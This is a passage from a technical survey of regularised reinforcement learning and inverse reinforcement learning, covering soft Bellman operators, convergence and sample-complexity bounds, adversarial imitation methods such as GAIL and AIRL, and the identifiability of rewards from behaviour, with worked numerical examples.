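$$B(s)=\frac{\sum_a Q(s,a)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}.$$

This average equals the log-sum-exp minus $\tau$ times the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, show that using it in the Bellman equation can cause serious problems. The contraction proof for soft values needs an operation that never widens the gap between two value estimates, and this average can widen it. Suppose $\tau=1$ and two actions are worth 2.4 and 0. Raising the first value by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 raises the average by 0.12, but raises the log-sum-exp by only 0.085.

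As a result, the equation can have several solutions. Suppose an agent can stop and get nothing, or continue and get 0.2 per step, with $\gamma=0.98$ and $\tau=1$. Continuing forever is worth 10. The averaged equation has three solutions for the value of the state: 0.33, 2.85 and 9.98. At the lowest, the agent expects so little from continuing that it stops with probability 0.37 at each step, which makes the low estimate correct. Value iteration converges to 0.33 from any starting guess below 2.85, and to 9.98 from any above it.

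Asadi and Littman published the first example of an MDP with two such solutions. It has two states, two actions and $\gamma=0.98$. They ran SARSA on it, which updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next, and the estimates kept jumping between the two solutions. The problem seems to be uncommon. Of 200 random MDPs, 3 had more than one solution, and value iteration failed to finish within 1,000 rounds on 8.

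Their replacement is mellowmax, $\tau\log\big(\tfrac1n\sum_i e^{x_i/\tau}\big)$, the log-sum-exp with uniform reference probabilities inside the sum. Value iteration with mellowmax finished on all 200 MDPs and took 201 rounds on average, compared with 232 for the operator it replaced.

However, a unique solution can be far from the original optimum. In the stopping example, mellowmax gives a value of 0.243, because always continuing incurs a KL penalty of 0.693 per step and earns a reward of only 0.2. The version with an entropy reward gives 10.002.

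Asadi and Littman also wanted a policy whose average $Q$ value equals the mellowmax, so that SARSA would converge. They chose the highest-entropy policy with this property, which is a softmax with a different temperature in each state. In the stopping example, this policy has a temperature of about 2 and continues 55 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the optimal policy under the KL objective. In a simulated taxi task their policy did no worse than an ordinary softmax, and in a lunar landing task it did better when each used its best settings.

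### Any convex regulariser

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extended the theory from entropy and KL terms to a larger class of regularisers. Let $\Omega$ be a strongly convex function of the action probabilities. Its convex conjugate, or Legendre-Fenchel transform, is

$$\Omega^*(q)=\max_p\Big\{\sum_a p_a q_a-\Omega(p)\Big\}.$$

This is the highest value of a single decision when action $a$ is worth $q_a$ and the penalty $\Omega(p)$ is subtracted. Setting $\Omega=-\tau H$ gives the log-sum-exp, and setting $\Omega=\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\cdot\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ gives the log-sum-exp weighted by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Like the log-sum-exp, $\Omega^*$ never falls when an action's value rises, and adding a constant to every action's value adds the same constant to $\Omega^*$, so the contraction proof still works. Because $\Omega$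 is strongly convex, the best $p$ is unique and equals the gradient of $\Omega^*$, just as the softmax is the gradient of the log-sum-exp. Geist and colleagues use this framework to analyse how errors propagate through a family of algorithms that includes variants of soft Q-learning.

The softmax gives every action some probability, and when there are many bad actions, these probabilities add up. To address this, Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, replace the Shannon entropy with $\tfrac12(1-\sum_a p_a^2)$, a form of Tsallis entropy. For two actions worth 1 and 0, the better one then has probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2\tau}$, capped at 1. At $\tau=1$ the agent never takes the worse action, while a softmax agent takes it 27 per cent of the time.

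With Tsallis entropy, the loss of original reward is at most $\tau/(2(1-\gamma))$ however many actions there are. The bound for ordinary entropy, $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, is about 14 times larger with 1,000 actions. However, path consistency is weaker with Tsallis entropy, because a policy that satisfies the consistency equation may fall short of the regularised optimum by up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the ordinary version guarantees optimality. In experiments, the Tsallis method performed better when there were many actions.

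### Planning over state-action frequencies

Neu and colleagues had already derived the soft Bellman equation from linear programming. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its average reward is $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in $\mu$. The agent must enter each state as often as it occupies it, so

$$\sum_b\mu(s',b)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s'.$$

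These constraints are linear too, and the policy follows from $\pi_\mu(a\mid s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_b\mu(s,b)$. Regularisation subtracts the KL penalty $\tau\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\log\big(\pi_\mu(a\mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)$ from the objective. Neu and colleagues prove that this penalty is convex in $\mu$, so the regularised problem has no inferior local maxima. Müller and Cayci give a two-state example in which the same penalty is not convex in the policy.

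Giving each flow constraint a multiplier $V(s)$ and solving for the maximum leads to

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\frac{r(s,a)-\lambda+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the best regularised average reward. This is the soft Bellman equation for average reward, and the soft values are the multipliers.

One could instead penalise the KL divergence between the joint frequencies $\mu$ and some reference frequencies. This penalises the agent for changing which states it visits as well as what it does in them. Relative entropy policy search (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2010) does this with the previous round's frequencies as the reference.

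### Fixed and moving references

When the reference moves with the agent instead of staying fixed, the temperature controls the speed of learning without shifting the final policy. In mirror descent, a general optimisation method, each round maximises the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. As the policy settles, the divergence between successive policies goes to zero and the penalty disappears. Rawlik and colleagues' repeated rounds of inference work this way, as do relative entropy policy search and, approximately, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a deep reinforcement learning method from 2015.

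Neu and colleagues show that the exact form of TRPO updates the policy by

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(A^{\pi_k}(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

where $A^{\pi_k}=Q^{\pi_k}-V^{\pi_k}$ is the ordinary advantage under the current policy. This is identical to an older algorithm with a known regret guarantee, so exact TRPO converges to an optimal policy. TRPO's inventors had claimed only that its policies never get worse. The result does not cover the approximations that neural networks require.

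A moving reference also averages out errors. For a single decision, suppose round $j$ uses noisy estimates $x_a+\varepsilon_{j,a}$ of the actions' worths. Starting from a uniform policy, $k$ rounds of updates multiply together to give

$$\pi_k(a)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{k}{\tau}\big(x_a+\bar\varepsilon_a\big)\Big),\qquad\bar\varepsilon_a=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\varepsilon_{j,a}.$$

This policy is optimal for the averaged estimates with an entropy reward at temperature $\tau/k$. Comparing it with the truly best action gives

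$$\max_a x_a-\sum_a\pi_k(a)\,x_a\;\le\;2\max_a|\bar\varepsilon_a|+\frac{\tau}{k}\log|A|.$$

With a fixed uniform reference, the policy depends only on the latest estimates, and the same argument gives a bound of $2\max_a|\varepsilon_{k,a}|+\tau\log|A|$. More rounds do not reduce either term. The second term is the bias from the fixed reference.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, but each round's estimate of the difference is either 3 or $-1$ with equal chance. With a fixed reference at $\tau=1$, the agent chooses the better action 61 per cent of the time on average, however many rounds it runs. With a moving reference, the chance that 100 rounds of estimates together fail to favour the better action is below one in a million. *Leverage the Average*, the 2020 analysis of KL regularisation by Vieillard and colleagues, is named after this averaging effect. Averaging helps only if the errors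 tend to cancel. If the same error makes the worse action look better in every round, a moving reference makes the agent increasingly likely to choose it.

A third option is to keep the reference fixed and lower the temperature. Neu and colleagues interpret A3C's entropy bonus as an approximation of this. They suspect that A3C does not converge, because it combines the bonus with ordinary advantages and the states visited by the current policy, so its objective changes from round to round.

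Their own experiment did not reveal the problem. An agent had to learn the layout of a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, with the largest furthest away. The A3C objective did about as well as a corrected version that is guaranteed to converge, and both did slightly better than the mirror descent methods. Value iteration with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed temperature did not find the optimal policy at any temperature they tried. When regularisation was very weak, every method settled too early on the reward of 50.

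### Convergence rates

The convergence results for policy gradients mostly concern the natural policy gradient, which uses KL divergence to measure the size of a step. With a separate parameter for each state and action, its update is the exact TRPO update with a step size $\eta$ in place of $1/\tau$. Kerimkulov and colleagues study the continuous-time version with a KL penalty against a fixed reference. After time $t$, the policy's regularised value falls short of the optimum by at most

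$$\frac{\tau}{(1-\gamma)(e^{\tau t}-1)}\,D_0,$$

where $D_0$ is the divergence of the optimal policy from the initial one, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the bound becomes $D_0/((1-\gamma)t)$. At $t=100$, a temperature of 0.1 makes it about 2,200 times smaller than the bound without regularisation. The penalty acts like curvature, even though the objective is not convex in the policy, and pulls the policy towards the optimum more strongly the further away it is.

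This faster convergence is towards the regularised optimum. To find how far that lies from the original one, Müller and Cayci use a link between fixed and moving references. If the continuous-time natural policy gradient runs without regularisation from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for a time $t$, the resulting policy is exactly the KL-regularised optimum at temperature $\tau=1/t$. Along this path,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\pi_t(a\mid s)=\pi_t(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi_t}(s,a).$$

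As the advantages approach their optimal values, the probability of a worse action decays at a rate equal to its shortfall, $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest positive shortfall in the MDP. Müller and Cayci bound the loss of original reward by a constant times $(1/\tau)^c\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $c$ is the total discounted KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference. If several policies are optimal, $c$ is computed for the one closest to the reference. A lower bound with the same exponential shows that the exponent is tight.

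The factor $(1/\tau)^c$ can be enormous, because with four actions, a uniform reference and $\gamma=0.99$, $c$ can be as large as 139. If $\Delta=0.1$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential bound is then informative only below a temperature of about 0.00008. At that temperature, the simple bound $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ already limits the loss to about 0.01 out of a possible 100. The exponential rate therefore matters mainly at very low temperatures, and the simple bound is often more useful in practice. The rate also applies only to the original reward that the policy earns. The regularised value can still be off by an amount proportional to $\tau$.

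Combining the two kinds of error shows what regularisation contributes when values are known exactly. The table gives the bounds after $k$ steps, omitting constants and polynomial factors.

| Natural policy gradient | Distance from | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Original optimum | $e^{-\Delta\eta k}$ |
| Fixed $\tau$ | Regularised optimum | $e^{-\tau\eta k}$ |
| Fixed $\tau$ | Original optimum | $e^{-\tau\eta k}+e^{-\Delta/\tau}$ |
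| $\tau=\sqrt{\Delta/(\eta k)}$ | Original optimum | $e^{-\sqrt{\Delta\eta k}}$ |

If the goal is the optimum of the original problem, the unregularised method has the best long-run guarantee. The advantage of the regularised method is that its rate does not depend on $\Delta$, which may be tiny and is usually unknown.

### Learning from samples

Regularisation makes small errors less harmful when an agent estimates values from data. If its $Q$ values are slightly wrong, its loss on the regularised objective is roughly the variance of the errors across actions, divided by $2\tau$. For actions worth 1 and 0 at $\tau=1$, overestimating the better one by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.00095, and by 0.2 about four times as much. Estimation errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples, so the loss shrinks as $1/N$.

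Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, works out the consequences for an agent with a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. Let $K$ be the number of state-action pairs and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon. Up to logarithmic factors, and apart from a minimum of about $KH$ samples, getting within $\epsilon$ of the regularised optimum takes

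$$\frac{KH^3}{\epsilon\,\max\{\epsilon,\tau\}}$$

samples, and no algorithm can do better unless $\epsilon$ is large. The ordinary problem takes $KH^3/\epsilon^2$. With $\tau=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, regularisation reduces the number of samples a hundredfold. In simulations with $H=40$, the loss fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ up to about $N=H^3/\tau^2$ samples per pair and in proportion to $1/N$ after that, as the theory predicts.

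The saving disappears if the goal is the unregularised optimum. Cen and colleagues' rule for getting within $\epsilon$ of it sets $\tau$ in proportion to $\epsilon/(H\log|A|)$, so the number of samples is again proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. At a very high temperature, learning is unnecessary because the reference policy is already within $H^3/(8\tau)$ of the regularised optimum. Liu also points out that the risk-seeking recursion from exact inference, which overvalued gambles in the 2008 path model, needs a number of samples exponential in $H/\tau$.

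Zhao, Ye and colleagues study an agent that learns while it acts in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their algorithm for single decisions estimates the rewards by least squares, adds a bonus where the estimate is uncertain, and draws its action from the resulting tilted distribution. After $T$ rounds its regret is at most of order $(d/\tau)\log(NT)$, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ measures how hard they are to tell apart. Standard bounds grow as $\sqrt T$. This bound grows more slowly because the loss in each round is at most proportional to the squared error of the reward estimate. Squared errors fall roughly as $1/t$ and add up to $\log T$, while the errors themselves fall as $1/\sqrt t$ and add up to $\sqrt T$.

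For MDPs, Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra factor of the horizon squared. They assume that the candidate value functions include the true one and that applying the soft Bellman equation to a candidate gives another candidate. A related 2024 result for single decisions had required a strong assumption about how well the data cover the possible actions.

The regret in these theorems is the shortfall on the KL-regularised objective. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, a uniform reference and $\tau=1$, an agent that follows the regularised optimum from the start has no regularised regret. But it takes the worse action 26.9 per cent of the time, so it loses 269 units of original reward over 1,000 rounds. For single decisions with a uniform reference, the regret in original reward is at most the regularised regret plus $T\tau\log|A|$. Choosing $\tau$ to minimise this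 sum gives a bound proportional to $\sqrt{T\log T}$, which is no better than the standard bound.

The logarithmic rate is therefore a gain only when the regularised objective is itself the goal. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) compares the temperature to the action gap, the margin between the best action and the next best, which similarly helps make ordinary problems tractable.

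### Robustness to changed rewards and transitions

A common argument for random policies is that they cope better when the world differs from the model. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a precise version for rewards, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021), among others, had obtained similar results. By the theorem, the regularised value of any policy equals its worst-case ordinary value over a certain set of reward functions. With a KL penalty, an adversary who knows the policy may add $\delta(s,a)$ to each reward as long as

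$$\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{-\delta(s,a)/\tau}\;\le\;1\quad\text{in every state }s.$$

The adversary's most harmful reward change is $\delta=-\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which lowers the reward for actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does. With rewards of 1 and 0, a uniform reference and $\tau=1$, an adversary facing the softmax policy changes both rewards to 0.620, the policy's regularised value. It can lower the expected reward of a policy that always takes the better action to $1-\log2=0.307$.

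However, the condition excludes many worrying reward changes. The adversary cannot lower one reward without raising another, so the theorem gives no guarantee when one action's reward is lower than expected and the others are unchanged. With an entropy reward in place of the KL penalty, the condition becomes $\sum_a e^{-\delta(s,a)/\tau}\le1$, which allows the adversary only to increase rewards.

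This theorem also keeps the transition probabilities fixed. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, start from the observation that soft policies are sensitive to those probabilities, and add protection separately. In the simplest case, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action independently from a given set, and the soft Bellman equation becomes

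$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_P\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]}{\tau}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is still a $\gamma$-contraction, so it has a unique solution.

In the earlier choice between a safe 6 and a gamble that yields 10 or 0, with $\tau=1$, an agent that believes the odds are even gambles 26.9 per cent of the time. If the real chance of winning is $0.3$, it earns 5.19 on average. An agent that plans for the worst chance between $0.3$ and $0.5$ values the gamble at 3, takes it 4.7 per cent of the time and earns 5.86. Always playing safe would earn 6, but the entropy reward still makes the agent gamble occasionally.

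## Recovering rewards with neural networks, 2016 to 2026

Ziebart's backward pass works only when the transition probabilities are known and the state space is small, and neither is true of a robot arm. From 2016 onwards, researchers replaced the backward pass with sampling and the weighted features with neural networks, which let them apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to real robots and simulated bodies. Other work established how much of a reward any algorithm can recover from behaviour.

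### Sampling the partition function

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the path model of 2008 but represented the reward $r_\theta(\zeta)$ of a path $\zeta$ by a neural network. They estimate the partition function $Z$ from $M$ paths drawn from some sampling distribution $q$:

$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(r_\theta(\zeta_j))}{q(\zeta_j)}.$$

For a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0, $Z=e+1=3.718$, but if $q$ is uniform, each sample gives an estimate of either 5.437 or 2. As in soft Q-learning, the best sampler is the soft-optimal policy, but that policy depends on the reward the algorithm is meant to learn.

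Guided cost learning improves the sampler and the reward together. In each round, the robot runs its current controller a few times and adds the resulting paths to the sample. The reward network then moves in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla r_\theta(\zeta_i^{\text{demo}})-\sum_j w_j\,\nabla r_\theta(\zeta_j),\qquad w_j\propto\frac{\exp(r_\theta(\zeta_j))}{q(\zeta_j)},$$

where the weights $w_j$ sum to 1. This is the 2008 gradient, observed features minus expected ones, with $\nabla r_\theta$ in place of the features. The controller then takes a small step towards higher reward. In a toy problem with a known answer, the method recovered the true distribution only with both the weights and an entropy term in the controller's objective.

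Finn and colleagues used guided cost learning to teach a PR2 robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup, guiding its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. An earlier cost function, which they had written by hand for the dish task, had made the robot crack a plate. With guided cost learning, the robot placed the dish every time and poured successfully in 84.7 per cent of attempts. An earlier method with a fixed sampling distribution never placed the dish successfully and had a 10 per cent success rate at pouring.

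The learned rewards were less reliable than the learned controllers. When Finn and colleagues trained a new controller on the final reward learned for the pouring task, it succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. They concluded that, for complex tasks, the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally.

### Imitation without a reward

If the aim is to copy the demonstrator, the reward may be an unnecessary detour. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out which policy results from inferring a reward and then optimising it. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. With $\tau=1$ and rewards in place of their costs, maximum causal entropy IRL solves

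$$\max_r\min_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-H(\pi)-\psi(r)\Big\},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $H(\pi)$ is the discounted causal entropy and $\psi$ is a penalty that limits overfitting.

Ho and Ermon prove that the maximum and minimum can be swapped. Suppose there is no penalty and any reward is allowed. If the learner visits some state-action pair more or less often than the demonstrator does, changing $r$ for that pair can make the objective arbitrarily large. The learner can prevent this only by matching $\rho_{\pi_E}$ exactly. The reward is then a set of multipliers that enforce the match, as the feature weights were in 2010.

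Exact matching is useless with few demonstrations, because most state-action pairs never appear in them. For a suitable penalty, the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\max_D\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)\Big\}.$$

Here the discriminator $D$ is a neural network that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. The learner receives a reward of $-\log(1-D)$, which increases as the discriminator rates its actions more likely to be the demonstrator's. Generative adversarial networks train image generators in a similar way, hence the algorithm's name, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL alternates gradient steps for the discriminator with TRPO steps for the policy. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls it perhaps one of the most influential works in its field.

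The hardest of Ho and Ermon's nine test tasks was making a simulated humanoid walk, with 376 measurements and 17 continuous controls. They trained an expert on the true reward and gave the learners recordings of about 50 steps each. One competitor was behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning. Its small errors lead to unfamiliar states, where it makes larger errors. Another competitor matched the expert's average features, as Abbeel and Ng had done.

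| Humanoid score (expert: 9,575) | 80 recordings | 240 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,397 | 5,661 |
| Feature matching | 5,093 | 5,192 |
| GAIL | 10,201 | 10,362 |

GAIL needed few recordings but about 75 million simulated steps of practice on this task. It also did worse than behavioural cloning on Reacher, a simpler task, with only four recordings. GAIL scored −67, behavioural cloning −11 and the expert −4.

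Entropy contributed little to these results. The theory requires it to make the optimal policy unique, but Ho and Ermon set $\lambda=0$ on every task except Reacher, where a small entropy term raised the score from −67 to −32. GAIL also doesn't produce a usable reward, because when the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, and $D=\tfrac12$ everywhere.

### What behaviour reveals about a reward

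To see what an observer could recover from unlimited data, suppose the agent is soft-optimal and the observer knows its policy, the transition probabilities, $\gamma$ and $\tau$. The policy formula gives $Q(s,a)-V(s)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and by definition $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. Eliminating $Q$ gives the inverse soft Bellman equation:

$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

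The observer knows everything on the right except $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that $V$ can be any function of the state. To check this, choose any $V$, define $r$ by the equation, and substitute it into the log-sum-exp:

$$\tau\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]}{\tau}\Big)=\tau\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{V(s)/\tau}=V(s).$$

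So $V$ is the unique solution of the soft Bellman equation for this reward, and the matching softmax policy is $\pi$. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards. The policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since its probabilities sum to 1 in each state, and the values are the remaining $n$.

Choosing a different $V$ changes the reward by potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, averaged over next states, for some function $\Phi$. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence.

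Suppose an agent moves between rooms A and B by pressing button A or button B, each of which takes it to the room of the same name. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in room A. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=1$. Then $V(A)-V(B)=1$, so the odds of pressing button A are $e^{0.9}$ to 1, and the agent presses it 71.1 per cent of the time. An agent that earns nothing for being in room A but $0.9$ for each press of button A behaves identically. Shaping with $\Phi(A)=1$ and $\Phi(B)=0$ turns the first reward into the second.

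The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. Substituting the inverse equation into the expected return of any other policy $\pi'$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]+\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi'$, so an observer can calculate how much better any policy is than any other without knowing $V$. But if someone swaps the wires on the buttons, the agent that likes room A will switch to button B, while the agent that likes button A will keep pressing it and usually end up in room B. To predict behaviour in a changed environment, the observer must know which of the two agents it is.

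### A discriminator that contains a reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, redesigned the discriminator so that it yields a reward that still works when the environment changes. It takes the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and only $f$ is learned. The learner's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so it maximises an entropy-regularised return with reward $f$ and $\tau=1$. When the learner matches the demonstrator, $D=\tfrac12$ and $f=\log\pi_E$, the demonstrator's soft advantage. This is a valid reward, with $V=0$ in the inverse equation, but in the example it is the reward for pressing buttons.

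Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Since $g$ does not depend on the action, it cannot reward a button press. The function $h$ absorbs the shaping. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then $g$ recovers the reward and $h$ recovers $V$, each up to a constant. The proof also requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly, meaning that some state can lead to either of them in one step, or through a chain of direct links. The two rooms satisfy this condition.

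In their main transfer test, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. After learning a reward from it, they shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3 on average over five runs. GAIL's policy, transferred directly, scored −58.8 and did not move forward. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the policy trained on the learned reward reached about 41% of that score.

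Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. In imitating a running "half-cheetah", the restricted version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840, close to the expert's 1,811. Fu and colleagues found little difference between GAIL and the unrestricted version on ordinary imitation tasks like this.

### Learning soft Q directly

Adversarial training can be unstable because two networks chase each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest by learning a single soft $Q$ function, from which both policy and reward follow. With $\tau=1$, let $V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ and

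$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_Q(s')].$$

In the IRL problem above, the inner minimisation over policies gives minus the best soft value from the start, which is now simply $-\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s_0)]$. With a penalty on squared rewards, the whole problem becomes

$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s_0)]-\frac1{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_Q^2]\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

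Along the demonstrator's paths, the discounted differences $V_Q(s)-\gamma V_Q(s')$ add up to $V_Q(s_0)$ on average. The first two terms therefore combine into $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[Q-V_Q]$, the expected log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. So when IQ-Learn learns only from recordings, it is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on the implied reward. The penalty links each step to the next and selects one reward from the many that fit.

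Given one demonstration of the humanoid task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. On a simulated hopping robot, its recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the training environment's transitions, so they do not carry over directly to a new environment.

The decomposition also applies to text, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The log-probability term is then the usual objective for training a language model on example texts, and IRL adds the penalty. But Fu and colleagues' argument for a unique reward does not apply, because each partial text has only one predecessor, and texts with different predecessors are never linked. Even a reward that depends only on the text so far therefore remains ambiguous. The per-token rewards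 derived from a fine-tuned language model are ambiguous in the same way.

### Two discount factors or two environments

A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor can resolve the ambiguity. In the example with two rooms, suppose the second agent has $\gamma=0.5$. If both agents value being in room A, the second presses button A with odds of $e^{0.5}$ to 1, or 62.2 per cent of the time. If they instead value pressing button A, the second presses it 71.1 per cent of the time, as the first does.

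Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two soft-optimal agents share a reward but differ in their discount factors, $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, or in their transition probabilities, $P$ and $\tilde P$. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing", which means that the equations

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

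have no solution in which both $w$ and $\tilde w$ vary between states. Such a solution would be a change in the two agents' values that altered the reward but neither policy. The two rooms pass this test for any two different positive discount factors. An environment in which actions do not affect the next state fails it, because behaviour there reveals only differences in immediate reward.

Observing a single agent can be enough to identify its reward if the agent has a deadline. As the deadline approaches, its policy changes in ways that depend on the reward, much as it would if the discount factor changed. For example, if the agent gets nothing after its last move, one that values being in room A has no preference between the buttons on that move, while one that values button A still presses it 71.1 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is unique up to a constant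 if it does not change over time, the final reward is known and the transitions are sufficiently varied.

Even when the reward is unique in theory, recovering it may take a great deal of data. If the two discount factors are 0.90 and 0.91, the rival explanations give predictions of the second agent's behaviour that differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Just reducing the standard error to that size takes roughly 50,000 observed choices. Uniqueness also requires that both agents share exactly the same reward and that the observer know both discount factors.

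### Estimation from limited records

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming something about the reward of one action. In Rust's study of bus engines, the cost of replacement is the same at every mileage, and so is the future that follows it. The inverse equation for replacement then gives

$$V(x)=\text{constant}-\tau\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid x)$$

at mileage $x$. The value of a bus can thus be read off how rarely the superintendent replaces its engine, and the equation for keeping the engine gives the running costs up to a constant.

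Entropy-regularised IRL and Rust's model imply the same choice probabilities, so statisticians can study them as one estimation problem. Belomestny and colleagues estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then use least squares to select a unique reward among those consistent with that policy. They bound the error in the reward in terms of the error in the estimated policy.

Rare actions are the main difficulty, because the reward depends on the logarithm of their probability. With 1,000 observed choices in a state, the standard error of $\tau\log\pi$ is about $0.03\,\tau$ for an action that the agent takes half the time and $0.31\,\tau$ for one that it takes 1 per cent of the time. If an action never appears in the records, its estimated reward is minus infinity unless the estimator includes a further assumption.

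### When people are not soft-optimal

All of this assumes that the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy for some known temperature, discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which of these assumptions can be wrong without changing how the inferred reward ranks policies. For the maximum causal entropy model, only the temperature can be wrong, because an error there just rescales the reward.

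The action-based model, which applies the softmax to ordinary optimal values, is equally fragile if the whole ranking of policies matters. If only the optimal policies need to be right, it tolerates any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors.

The causal entropy model can rank outcomes wrongly when the demonstrator follows the action-based model. For example, a demonstrator might choose between two doors, with no discounting. The first door leads to two actions worth 1.1 each, and the second leads to actions worth 1 and 0. Under the action-based model at $\tau=1$, the demonstrator takes each route through the first door with probability 0.262 and the better route through the second with probability 0.347. The causal entropy model treats a more probable route as a better one, so an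 analyst using it concludes that the second door leads to the best outcome by a margin of 0.28, when the first door is actually better by 0.1.

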